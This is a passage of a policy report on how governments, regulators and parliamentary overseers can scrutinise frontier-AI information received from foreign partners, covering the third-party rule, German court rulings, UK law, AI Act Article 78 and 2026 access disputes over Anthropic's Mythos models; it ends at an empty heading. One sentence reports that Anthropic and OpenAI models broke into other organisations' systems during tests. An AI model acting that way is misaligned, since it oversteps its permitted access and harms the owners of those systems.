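# How national regulators can audit AI developments they learn of only through foreign partners

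## How does a government come to know of an AI development only through a foreign partner?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, come from a handful of companies, most of them American. Governments elsewhere have good reason to learn what these models can do, since a model that finds software flaws can find them in the systems of any country's hospitals or tax office. But a developer (a company that trains frontier models) often talks first to its home government. In late November 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that unpublished versions of its Claude model had helped find a theoretical quantum algorithm that makes the mathematical problems behind two US encryption standards easier to solve. Anthropic had given the results to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic reports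 theoretical weaknesses in two US crypto standards*, which mentions no other government. The method is impractical for now, so it mattered little who heard first. A minister in Berlin or Canberra might first hear of a more urgent finding from an American or British colleague, on condition of not passing it on.

Partner-supplied information is information that one government receives from another on conditions the sender sets. The usual condition is the third-party rule, under which the recipient needs the sender's consent to pass the information on or use it for a new purpose. A government can therefore end up acting on information that its own regulators and parliament are not allowed to see.

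### Regulators, review bodies and AI security institutes

A regulator is a public authority with legal power over developers or users of AI. The clearest case is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request technical documentation and other information from developers. It soon wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Euronews reporting summarised in Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the Commission thought the companies' voluntary statements were inadequate.

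Review bodies such as parliamentary committees, inspectors-general and ombudsmen check the government's own conduct, mostly by questioning ministers and officials. British experience shows how much they depend on the answers. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the UK's testing institute had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on models under test (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Five months later a minister in the House of Lords volunteered that kind of detail about two Anthropic models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the January refusal was evidently a choice.

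Committees have also had mixed results. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, wrote to the Commons Treasury Committee about frontier models in July 2026, and the committee published the letter online in September (NCSC, *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026). The Business and Trade Committee had more difficulty. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, its chair, Byrne (2026), complained that the testing institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request and had then proposed a date when members would be away. That inquiry was about AI and the workforce, and Byrne's letter does not mention secrecy, but a committee that struggles to arrange an ordinary meeting is unlikely to find a classified one easier to arrange.

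An AI security institute is a government body that tests frontier models, usually by agreement with developers and without power to compel them. The UK set up the best-known one in 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a Commons committee that "Security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. It has £360 million in government funding, compared with about $10 million this year for its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore are among the countries with similar bodies.

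No law obliges developers to let such an institute in. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. In return, it can offer competent testing. By April 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* attributes the institute's early access to that staff and its relationships with the companies. The AI Office had more than 125 people, but as recently as the previous autumn it was struggling to hire and had empty leadership posts.

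The voluntary arrangement gives testers early access, sometimes before a regulator has any legal basis to act. But the institute cannot enforce it, so if a developer stops sharing, or the developer's government asks it to stop, the institute can do little more than complain.

### Three channels and four kinds of information

Governments exchange what they know about AI through three main channels. The oldest links different countries' security services, meaning their intelligence agencies and the cyber agencies that work alongside them. In mid-2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) signed a joint statement on cyber risks from frontier AI. *It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma* (Nayyar, 2026) describes the statement's advice as a return to first principles of risk management. Outsiders can read such a public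 statement, but they cannot infer from it what the agencies told one another beforehand.

AI security institutes can share information through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At its inaugural meeting, participants undertook to share research findings, results of domestic evaluations and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves each member to decide what to share. Members were still surprised in June 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos models. At a meeting in Seoul the following month, delegates from the institutes called for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar step, according to the head of South Korea's institute, interviewed for *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026).

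In the third channel, a regulator passes a foreign counterpart information it obtained using its legal powers. This channel is barely available for frontier models. The EU's powers over their developers date only from August 2026, so it has had little time to collect anything worth passing on.

The home affairs and security ministers of the five countries also met directly, in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. Their communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), has a short passage on AI. The ministers committed to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models", to support secure innovation and strengthen cyber security. They discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and they compared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials rehearse a crisis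 on paper. The commitment is soft, since the ministers did not define "timely" or name the bodies that should get access. They published no list of the characteristics they had discussed, and the passage on AI does not mention regulators or parliaments.

The information a partner shares matters as much as the channel it uses. The least a partner can send is a warning that a model with a certain capability now exists and that the recipient should patch its systems. The recipient can act on this warning but has no evidence to check.

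A partner's test result also gives the regulator a measurement. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 of computing. Its staff had planned to use that test for several more months. A foreign official who received only those figures would rightly be alarmed, but might misread them. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the NCSC stressed that the OpenAI models it had tested lacked the barriers against cyberattack found in the public versions. The figures therefore show what the model can do without those safeguards, not how much of that an ordinary customer could get out of it.

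A full report should include the tasks the testers set, the number of attempts they allowed and the safeguards that were running, so that another expert can dispute the conclusion. With access to the model, the recipient can also run its own tests rather than trust the partner's work, but whoever grants the access decides which version the recipient sees.

### What institutes were advised to share

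The more a piece of information would let a recipient check, the less willing a sender is likely to be to share it. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, built this reluctance into a scheme for the British and American institutes, which at the time knew far more about frontier models than the rest of the network. For any item that would be useful to share, the institute asks whether the item includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or raise national security risks. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the item by default. If either is clearly yes, it should not share the item with the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally bilaterally. It should decide less certain cases individually.

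| Tier | What falls into it | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Preliminary research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed test methods; results of tests, once the model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results of pre-release tests, before release; pre-release access to the model; developers' reports of cyber incidents; model weights and other trade secrets | Withhold from the network, perhaps share bilaterally |

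The table is discouraging for a regulator abroad. The top row holds standards, definitions, testing software and advice on running an institute, but nothing about what any particular model can do. Test results are lower down. Before release, when a government could still prepare, both the findings and the model itself are in the bottom row. The bilateral exception also matters because it directs the most sensitive items towards private exchanges between allies, where conditions on onward use are most likely.

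Because developers cooperate voluntarily, Thurnherr argues, an institute has to keep their trust, and it loses that trust if a company's secrets leak from a foreign government. Thurnherr acknowledges that part of the case for withholding information would fall away if the institutes gained legal powers. The paper calls itself a tentative proposal and gives no sign that either institute adopted the scheme. It also treats Britain and America as two well-informed countries that each decide what to tell everyone else. Thurnherr listed the loss of the two institutes' information advantage among the developments that could make the framework outdated, and something close to that happened to one of the institutes in September 2026.

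### Access to the Mythos models, April to December 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company believed that the model's skill at finding security vulnerabilities could make large cyberattacks more likely, so it did not release the model generally. Instead, it gave access to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

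Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed talks with Anthropic. The Decoder reported that those talks gave the BSI some insight into how Anthropic's model worked but no chance to test it. The AI Office would not say whether it had access. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that by 11 May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access, while OpenAI was already sharing its cyber model with the AI Office.

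For those few weeks, the best independent account of Mythos that a German official could consult was British. It was public, which proved useful because second-hand versions of it differ. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute warned Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. According to The Decoder's summary, the institute saw a significant leap but could not say with certainty whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Anyone can check both versions against the original. If the institute had sent its findings to Berlin in confidence, only the few officials cleared to see them could have done so.

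In late May Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A US export directive complicated the months of negotiation that followed by barring foreign nationals from the newer Mythos 5 and its sister model, Fable 5, for less than three weeks in June (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. He said ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched on 1 September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

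The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that a Cabinet Office spokesperson, asked about this, did not dispute it and pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. The institute later confirmed the lack of access in a letter published in September and quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, writing that Anthropic had made clear at the release that no organisation outside the US had access. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 six days after the end of the Sydney meeting, where ministers had committed to timely access.

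The reason is much less certain than the fact. On 24 September Mint relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately. The British government said that the two countries were working closely together, which is consistent with the report being either true or false.

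The request was probably made, since two newsrooms reported it independently, with three anonymous sources. Their reports do not establish that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of it, and the company gave no public explanation. The American official also told Politico that the request followed existing US policy for every new frontier model. That seems hard to reconcile with the British tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release, unless American testers had gone first.

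On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. Reuters could not immediately get comment from the White House or the developers, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan said in a speech that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that ministers had spent several weeks working with the US government and the companies "to retain access". This suggests that access had been under threat, so the speech is the nearest thing to official confirmation of the September reports. He did not mention Mythos 5.1. Pressed on whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test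 latest AI models, minister says*.

The institute has continued to have access to OpenAI's models since then, and the company confirmed that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. No one has confirmed whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that ENISA has begun testing models from the French developer Mistral. This gives the EU practice on a developer within its own borders but no information about Mythos.

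On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he was opening the institute's expertise to other countries, an offer set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A government that accepts may gain a good deal, but it will rely on the institute for what it learns about the model, and the institute itself relies on the developer's consent and, if the September reports are right, on Washington's.

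### Two questions for an audit

In a case like this one, a regulator has to judge whether the model is safe. That requires someone to test the model, or to obtain results from a tester whose methods the regulator has grounds to trust. In September 2026, no public body outside the United States could test Mythos 5.1.

A review body should judge whether our own government acted properly on what its partner told it. Much of the evidence is in domestic records of who received a warning and when, what they asked about it, and what they then did. Whether the warning was accurate is a separate question, since a ministry may respond sensibly to one that turns out to be wrong, or take no action for a month on one that turns out to be right. British testers could not examine Mythos 5.1, but a Westminster committee could still ask when ministers first heard of the White House request and what they did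 about it before the newspapers found out.

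## Why can a review body be barred from information that an ally supplied?

A committee that learns when a minister received an ally's warning will usually want to read the warning too. The minister may reply that, under the third-party rule, the ally has to agree first. The rule comes from intelligence work, so nearly all the law and evidence on it concerns spying. Applying it to frontier models is an analogy, but a close one, because a government can attach the same condition to a test result as to an intercepted phone call.

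### What the rule forbids

The rule bans both passing information on and putting it to a new use. Both bans appear in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016*, which settled a German dispute over American search terms. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a 2017 study of the then 28 member states, describes them in much the same way.

The ban on new uses applies even when an ally allows its information to be shared. Suppose an ally tells a cyber agency that a new model can break into a common type of server, so that the agency can warn hospitals. The agency cannot show the message to the AI regulator if the ally regards the regulator as a third party. Even if the ally lets the regulator read the message, the regulator cannot use it as evidence against the developer, because the ally sent it to protect networks.

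The German court held that the sender's intention also determines who counts as a third party, so a ministry in Berlin cannot avoid the rule by declaring a committee to be part of the German state. But the sender can always consent to disclosure, and the court added, citing a Canadian judgment of 2009, that the receiving state must make all reasonable efforts to obtain that consent. A review body can therefore ask whether officials requested permission, and criticise them if they did not, without seeing the material.

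Officials may not often ask an ally for permission to share its information with a review body. *Access to Information by Intelligence and Security Service Oversight Bodies* (Wills and Buckland, 2012) reports a widespread belief that services avoid such requests for fear of losing their reputation as "trusted recipients". It also says that no public data exist on how many requests services make or how many succeed, so this is only informed opinion.

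Some formal agreements include the rule, such as the one the EU and NATO made in 2003. Intelligence services often work from memoranda that are not legally binding, but they follow the rule whether or not a document mentions it. The German court found that no legal sanction enforces it. Services comply because each wants its own secrets kept and wants others to think it reliable. Germany imposes similar terms as a sender, and it could hardly expect allies to respect them if it ignored theirs. The Fundamental Rights Agency reports that when the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, sends data abroad, the agreement must limit use of the data to the purpose of the transfer and reserve the right to ask how the recipient used them.

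Besides protecting sources and trust, the rule stops governments from mistaking one report, received by several routes, for several independent reports. That mistake could easily be made with AI. If British and Australian officials each passed on the same American test result without naming its origin, a fourth government might believe that two countries had tested the model independently.

### Is the review body a third party?

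No general definition settles whether a country's own overseers are third parties, and most legislatures have not tried to write one. The Fundamental Rights Agency found that 17 of the 28 states had no clear provision on whether overseers could examine international cooperation. Some countries took the lack of a provision to mean that overseers could examine it, while others considered it together with the third-party rule and concluded that they could not.

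The other eleven states had taken a position, according to the agency's chapter *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*. France, Ireland and Spain excluded information supplied by foreign services from oversight. Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Romania applied the same oversight to it as to domestic material. Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden limited oversight of it, and in Germany oversight depended on the type of surveillance. These findings are from 2017, and Germany has since changed its law.

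Whether a review body can see an ally's information can depend on how the law is worded, as it does in Britain. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members drawn from both Houses of Parliament, oversees the three main intelligence agencies. Under Schedule 1 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, an agency or department asked for information by the committee must either provide it or say that a minister has decided against doing so. The minister may withhold information supplied by a foreign government if that government has not consented to its disclosure and the minister also considers that, in the interests of national security, the committee should not see it.

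An ally's objection is therefore not enough reason to refuse on this ground. A minister who believes that the committee can keep the document secret may hand it over despite the objection. The Fundamental Rights Agency groups British law with French and Spanish provisions that exempt foreign material from parliamentary oversight, which makes the British bar sound more automatic than it is. However, the minister can also refuse on a separate ground, which covers anything that it would be proper to keep from an ordinary Commons select committee and is not limited to national security.

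When the committee looks into a particular operation, it can consider only what the agencies volunteer, unless the prime minister asks it to investigate or agrees that the operation is over and of significant national interest. According to the explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 already contained the provision on foreign consent.

The EOS Committee, Norway's intelligence overseer, compares several of these bodies in its *Brief overview of intelligence and security oversight bodies in certain countries*. The table combines its account with the other sources. Only the first row is based directly on the text of a statute; the others are based on court rulings or surveys of the law.

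| Body | Access to material from allies | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK: Intelligence and Security Committee (parliamentary) | A minister may refuse if the ally does not consent and national security requires it | *Justice and Security Act 2013*, Schedule 1 |
| UK: Investigatory Powers Tribunal (judicial) | Full, whatever the classification | EOS Committee |
| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | May not require "operationally sensitive information" | Intelligence Services Act 2001, as quoted by Wills and Buckland |
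| France: CNCTR (independent experts) | None | EOS Committee; the Fundamental Rights Agency cites article L. 833-2 of the Internal Security Code |
| Belgium: Standing Committee I (independent experts) | Full; not a third party | Fundamental Rights Agency |
| Netherlands: CTIVD (independent experts) | Full, with direct access to the services' systems | EOS Committee |
| Sweden: two oversight bodies | Unclear | Fundamental Rights Agency |
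| Germany: Bundestag committee of inquiry | Refused the American search terms | Federal Constitutional Court, 2016 |
| Germany: Independent Control Council | All information in the BND's systems | EOS Committee |

Wills and Buckland cite the Australian phrase as an example of a bar on information about sources, methods and operations. How far it covers material from allies depends on how the act defines it. Their quotation is from 2012, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's compilation, *Intelligence Services Act 2001* (2024), includes amendments up to 2024, so an Australian committee should argue from the current text.

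Sweden's position is unclear because the Fundamental Rights Agency lists it both among the countries that limit oversight of foreign material and, two pages later, among those that do not regard the overseer as a third party. Sweden has two main overseers, and the statements may refer to different ones. The intelligence services must at least tell one of them, the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, which countries they cooperate with and on what principles, but the inspectorate could know this without having read any foreign reports.

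Access depends partly on the type of body. Britain can keep an American report from its parliamentary committee, while a tribunal has the right to read it. Parliamentary committees have the least access, and most of those in the 2017 study could not see classified information from foreign services. The usual argument is that politicians will leak. Wills and Buckland think this fear is often unfounded, since there are few examples of overseers leaking secrets compared with governments and the services themselves. The French case does not fit the pattern. The CNCTR includes senior judges and a communications expert as well as four members of parliament, and the EOS Committee notes that it lacks an access right that many other expert bodies have.

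### The German ruling of 2016

Germany's highest court had already considered the rule in 2009, in a case about an earlier Bundestag inquiry into the BND. According to Wills and Buckland, the court took the position that the rule does not absolutely bar access. Its 2016 and 2020 rulings concerned different kinds of bodies, which explains why they appear to contradict each other.

The BND had intercepted communications at an internet hub and searched them using terms, known as selectors, that the American National Security Agency (NSA) supplied. In the summer of 2013 the press reported that the searches had affected EU offices and people whom the German constitution protects. The Bundestag, the German parliament, set up a committee of inquiry in March 2014, and the committee asked for the selector lists. The government supplied other evidence but withheld the lists because the United States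 had not agreed to release them. The Left and Green parliamentary groups took the government to court.

The judges began with the committee of inquiry's right to demand government files, which in principle covered the lists. Germany's promise to the United States could not restrict that right directly, since international obligations rank below the constitution. The government also could not treat the Bundestag as an outsider, because parliament shares responsibility for the welfare of the state and has its own secrecy rules, backed by criminal penalties.

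The government still won, because the court found a constitutional interest on its side too. The constitution makes the executive responsible for foreign policy and for keeping the intelligence services working. The government argued that it could do neither if its partners stopped cooperating. The United States had said it regarded the committee as a third party, and the government had asked for its consent but not received it. The judges accepted the government's forecast of damage as plausible without examining it closely, because they allow the government wide discretion in foreign affairs.

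The court then weighed the two interests. The committee already knew the main areas of the cooperation, what kinds of selectors the NSA had supplied, how the BND filtered them and how many it had rejected. An expert had also read the lists and reported to the committee, although the court said this did not satisfy the committee's right to see them. The committee mainly lacked the names of the targets, which the court considered a matter of general political interest and not essential to oversight.

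Under this reasoning, a government that withheld everything, or never asked its ally, would find it harder to justify its refusal. A government must also give substantial reasons for refusing. The court found the government's written refusal of June 2015 too vague on its own, and accepted it only because officials had already explained the agreements to the committee in detail.

The G 10 Commission, which checks surveillance in individual cases, also asked for the lists, was refused, and went to court. In *2 BvE 5/15* (September 2016), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the commission was not entitled to bring that kind of case.

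The main ruling drew quick criticism. *Selektoren-Urteil des BVerfG* (von Achenbach and Nešković, 2016) argued that the court had shrunk parliament to a dwarf, with far-reaching consequences for control of the intelligence services. Under the court's reasoning, the sender decides who is a third party, and the sender's threats count as evidence of the harm that disclosure would cause. An ally that wants to keep its information from a foreign parliament can therefore improve its chances by threatening more.

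### The German ruling of 2020

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) came from a different panel of judges and concerned the law on the BND's surveillance of foreign communications. The court held that the constitution's fundamental rights apply to this surveillance, contrary to what the legislature had assumed. It concluded that independent bodies must therefore be able to check the whole process, including cooperation with foreign services.

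The third-party rule was an obstacle, but the court noted that the German government can influence how it works, because the rule rests on administrative practice and agreements between services. Whether an overseer counts as a third party also depends on how the state has organised that overseer and on what the services have agreed. The court therefore concluded that the legislature had to create overseers whom foreign partners would have no grounds to treat as third parties. These overseers must be independent, strictly bound to secrecy, and separate from parliament and its political channels. The government had to change its agreements with foreign services to match, though it remained bound by assurances it had already given.

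The court also said that this oversight must have two parts. One must resemble a court, with members as independent as judges and the power to make final decisions. The other must be able to make random checks on its own initiative. Both need access to all documents, and the BND must give them information about its software and let them into its premises at any time. It must also document how it processes data so that inspectors can check each step.

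The judges gave the legislature until 31 December 2021 to pass a new law. The Independent Control Council followed in 2022. According to the EOS Committee, the Council has a right to access all information in the BND's systems but no duty to report its findings to the public.

Parliament gained much less, because the court expressly left its powers as they had been after 2016 and allowed secrecy to limit what the new overseers tell the Bundestag's oversight panel. That panel must still hear about their work regularly. If the overseers cannot resolve a dispute with the BND, they must be able to take their criticism to parliament and the public in abstract terms. So a member of parliament may learn only that an inspector read the American document and found something wrong with how the BND handled it.

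### Do allies share less when overseers can read their material?

Defenders of the rule say that allies will send less information if they cannot control who reads it. The best public evidence is the American reaction in the selector case. The German government told the committee that recent breaches had led partners to restrict or end exchanges. The United States had already taken steps and had announced further consequences if the committee received the lists. In its press release on the case, the Federal Constitutional Court said that even a temporary drop in information would leave an intolerable gap in security.

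This is evidence, but it comes from a government that was defending its own refusal, and the court deferred to that government's judgment. The order does not quantify how much information Germany had lost or stood to lose. It also records that the American services answer to committees of Congress with far-reaching powers, including over sources and methods. The United States evidently objected to a foreign parliament reading American material, not to parliamentary oversight of intelligence in general.

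Critics of the rule argue that it gives a foreign state a say in how a democracy controls its own officials. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner recommended in 2015 that overseers have access to everything an intelligence service holds, so that foreign bodies would not have "an effective veto". The German court ruled for the government but acknowledged that growing cooperation partly separates intelligence gathering from democratic responsibility, because foreign services supply some of the information on which decisions are based.

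The critics can also point to countries that give overseers full access and still exchange information with allies. The Dutch CTIVD has investigated its services' cooperation with foreign partners several times, which it could not have done if those partners had stopped cooperating. *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* reports that Belgium's Standing Committee I supported the international exchange of information about foreign terrorist fighters while insisting on its right to check that exchange. In 2020, the German court cited the access rights of Britain's tribunal and Investigatory Powers Commissioner as proof that full oversight and cooperation can coexist.

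Those examples show that access does not end cooperation, but it may still reduce it. Nobody outside the services knows what the Dutch or the Belgians would have received under stricter secrecy. The Fundamental Rights Agency argues that full access will improve cooperation, since well-supervised services produce more trustworthy information, but it gives no measurements to support this.

The two bodies of evidence can be reconciled. The American threats concerned a government that might break a promise after receiving the material, while the Dutch, Belgian and British examples concern overseers whose right of access was a standing feature of the system. An ally can plan for an inspector it knows about, but it has much better reason to be angry if someone reads a document after it was told they never would. The evidence therefore supports keeping existing promises, but gives little support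 for new ones that exclude inspectors. A government negotiating an exchange on frontier models should name its inspector as part of the receiving state before the first test result arrives, because this will be much harder to ask for afterwards.

### What this means for information about AI models

None of the cases above applied these laws to information about an AI model. The German rulings were about surveillance, and legislators wrote the national provisions for intelligence work. A minister may still have used one of these provisions to withhold an AI warning without outsiders knowing. The British act, for example, requires the minister to tell the committee about a refusal but not to make it public.

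The British provision could already cover such a warning. It applies to information from a foreign government or one of its agencies, and the sender need not be an intelligence service. A result from the American government's testing centre would qualify if that government refused consent. A message that Anthropic sent directly to a British department would not qualify, because a company is not a government, and the minister would need a different ground for withholding it. The committee would also need authority to examine the subject, because its remit beyond the three agencies covers only the security activities listed in a published memorandum agreed with the prime minister.

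The review bodies with the best access to foreign secrets may have no mandate to examine a warning about AI. Britain's tribunal hears complaints about investigatory powers. Germany's Independent Control Council covers the BND's technical surveillance of foreigners abroad and its cooperation with foreign intelligence services. If the NSA warned the BND about a model, the council might be able to examine the exchange. If an American cyber agency sent the same warning to the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the warning would fall outside the council's remit. The constitutional argument of 2020 would also be harder to make, because it rested on the rights of people under surveillance, and a report on a model's hacking skills need not involve anyone's private messages.

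The case for secrecy may also weaken faster for AI test results than for reports from human sources. A report from a human source can endanger that person for decades. A test result may reveal a developer's secrets or a way to attack unpatched systems, but much of that danger passes once engineers have fixed the flaw or the tester has published. Wills and Buckland propose that anyone who refuses to give an overseer information should consider whether it has already been disclosed elsewhere, what specific risk disclosure would create and what efforts officials made to obtain consent. By that standard, a minister could have had reason to withhold the British institute's findings on Mythos Preview before the institute published them, but very little a week later.

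A regulator's position is less certain than a parliamentary committee's. In 2016 the German court saw no need to decide whether the third-party rule applies to parliamentary overseers in general, "let alone in relation to regulatory authorities". A regulator that learns of a model through an ally cannot assume that these rulings give it a right to the file. The EU's AI Office must also follow the confidentiality article of the AI Act.

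## Which limits apply to AI regulators in particular?

Article 78 is an example of confidentiality between authorities. American classification, American export control and promises that testers have made to developers can also limit an AI regulator. Different people can lift different limits, so a regulator that wants to read or quote a foreign test result has to work out whom to ask.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

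The EU published its amendments to the AI Act on 24 July 2026, and they entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends no articles between Article 77 and Article 95, so Article 78 keeps its original wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the act, includes the full text of Article 78.

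Paragraph 1 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the act to keep information they obtain in their work confidential. This is meant to protect trade secrets (including source code), inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The duty extends beyond information from developers, so the AI Office would also have to protect a test result that a foreign institute sent to help it supervise a model. The protection of trade secrets has exceptions, taken from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, for cases such as whistleblowing in the public interest.

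Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. This protects developers but could hamper a later audit. If a review body examines a decision two years later, the regulator may already have lawfully deleted the evidence, unless public records law required it to keep a copy.

Paragraph 3 comes closest to the third-party rule but is much narrower. It requires an authority to consult the national authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it, but the authority can still disclose if the supplier objects. On the natural reading, the duty applies only to certain high-risk systems used by police, border, immigration or asylum authorities, and only when disclosure would endanger public and national security. The supplier must also be an authority within the EU system.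 An American or British institute that sends a test result to the Commission therefore has no right under this paragraph to be consulted, and needs a promise from the Commission if it wants control over the result.

The same paragraph sets a useful precedent for inspectors. When a police or immigration authority builds its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises. Supervising authority staff who have the right security clearance can read it immediately on request or obtain a copy.

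Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. Article 78 therefore gives them little reason not to warn hospitals about a dangerous model, although the warning might have to leave out how the model works.

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" under arrangements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The UK's AI Security Institute is not a regulator, so it does not clearly qualify. The AI Office could ask the developer to agree to the exchange, or it could send the institute only non-confidential material.

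The developer can therefore waive much of Article 78's confidentiality protection by consenting to disclosure of its own secrets, but it cannot waive the protection of national security or of someone else's investigation. The article does not mention parliaments, so a parliamentary committee needs a right of access under other law.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 only appears to balance companies' secrets against regulators' needs. The post considers one safeguard too weak, quoting Article 78 as saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but those words are not in the text. The closest provision, in paragraph 1, lists effective implementation of the act among the interests that confidentiality should protect. The post may therefore understate the problem.

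Some domestic bodies gained a clearer way to obtain documents in July 2026. Under the revised Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documents from the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. That authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. The recipient must then also keep the documents confidential under Article 78, so the duty of confidentiality does not prevent them from being shared.

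### National security lies outside the act

Article 2 of the AI Act leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. If the NSA warns the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, about a model, the Act gives the AI Office no right to see the warning. A government might argue the same about a warning to its civilian cyber agency, since the exclusion applies whichever body a state entrusts with national security tasks. Germany can still tell the AI Office if the United States agrees.

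A separate exclusion covers AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Selling a general-purpose model to an army as well as to other customers therefore does not exempt a developer from the act. The act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, which is when an American tester is most likely to have something new to report.

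### How banking law treats the same problem

Bank supervisors have exchanged confidential findings for decades, and EU law gives the supervisor that supplied the findings much more control over them. The main rules are in the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, which is only a comparison here because it does not apply to tests of AI models.

| Question | AI Act, Article 78 | Capital Requirements Directive, Articles 53 to 59 |
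|---|---|---|
| Must the authority that supplied the information agree before it goes further? | No; a duty to consult it applies in a few policing and border cases | Yes, expressly, before information from another member state goes to a non-EU authority or a parliamentary inquiry |
| What may the recipient use it for? | The article sets no general list of uses | Listed supervisory tasks, penalties and related court cases; after onward disclosure, only purposes the supplying authority agreed to |
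| Can a parliamentary inquiry receive it? | The article does not say | National law may allow it, if the inquiry has a precise mandate, needs the information and is bound to secrecy |
| What can the public learn? | Whatever is not confidential | Summaries that do not identify individual banks |

The banking rules resemble the third-party rule, but they also set out what a parliamentary inquiry must do to gain access. Compared with those rules, the AI Act gives a foreign sender less legal control over its information and gives a parliamentary committee less legal help in obtaining it. Both will depend on the agreement under which the information was shared, which may be secret. A government drafting an AI agreement could copy the banking conditions for parliamentary inquiries, though the supplying authority would keep its veto.

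### Promises to developers

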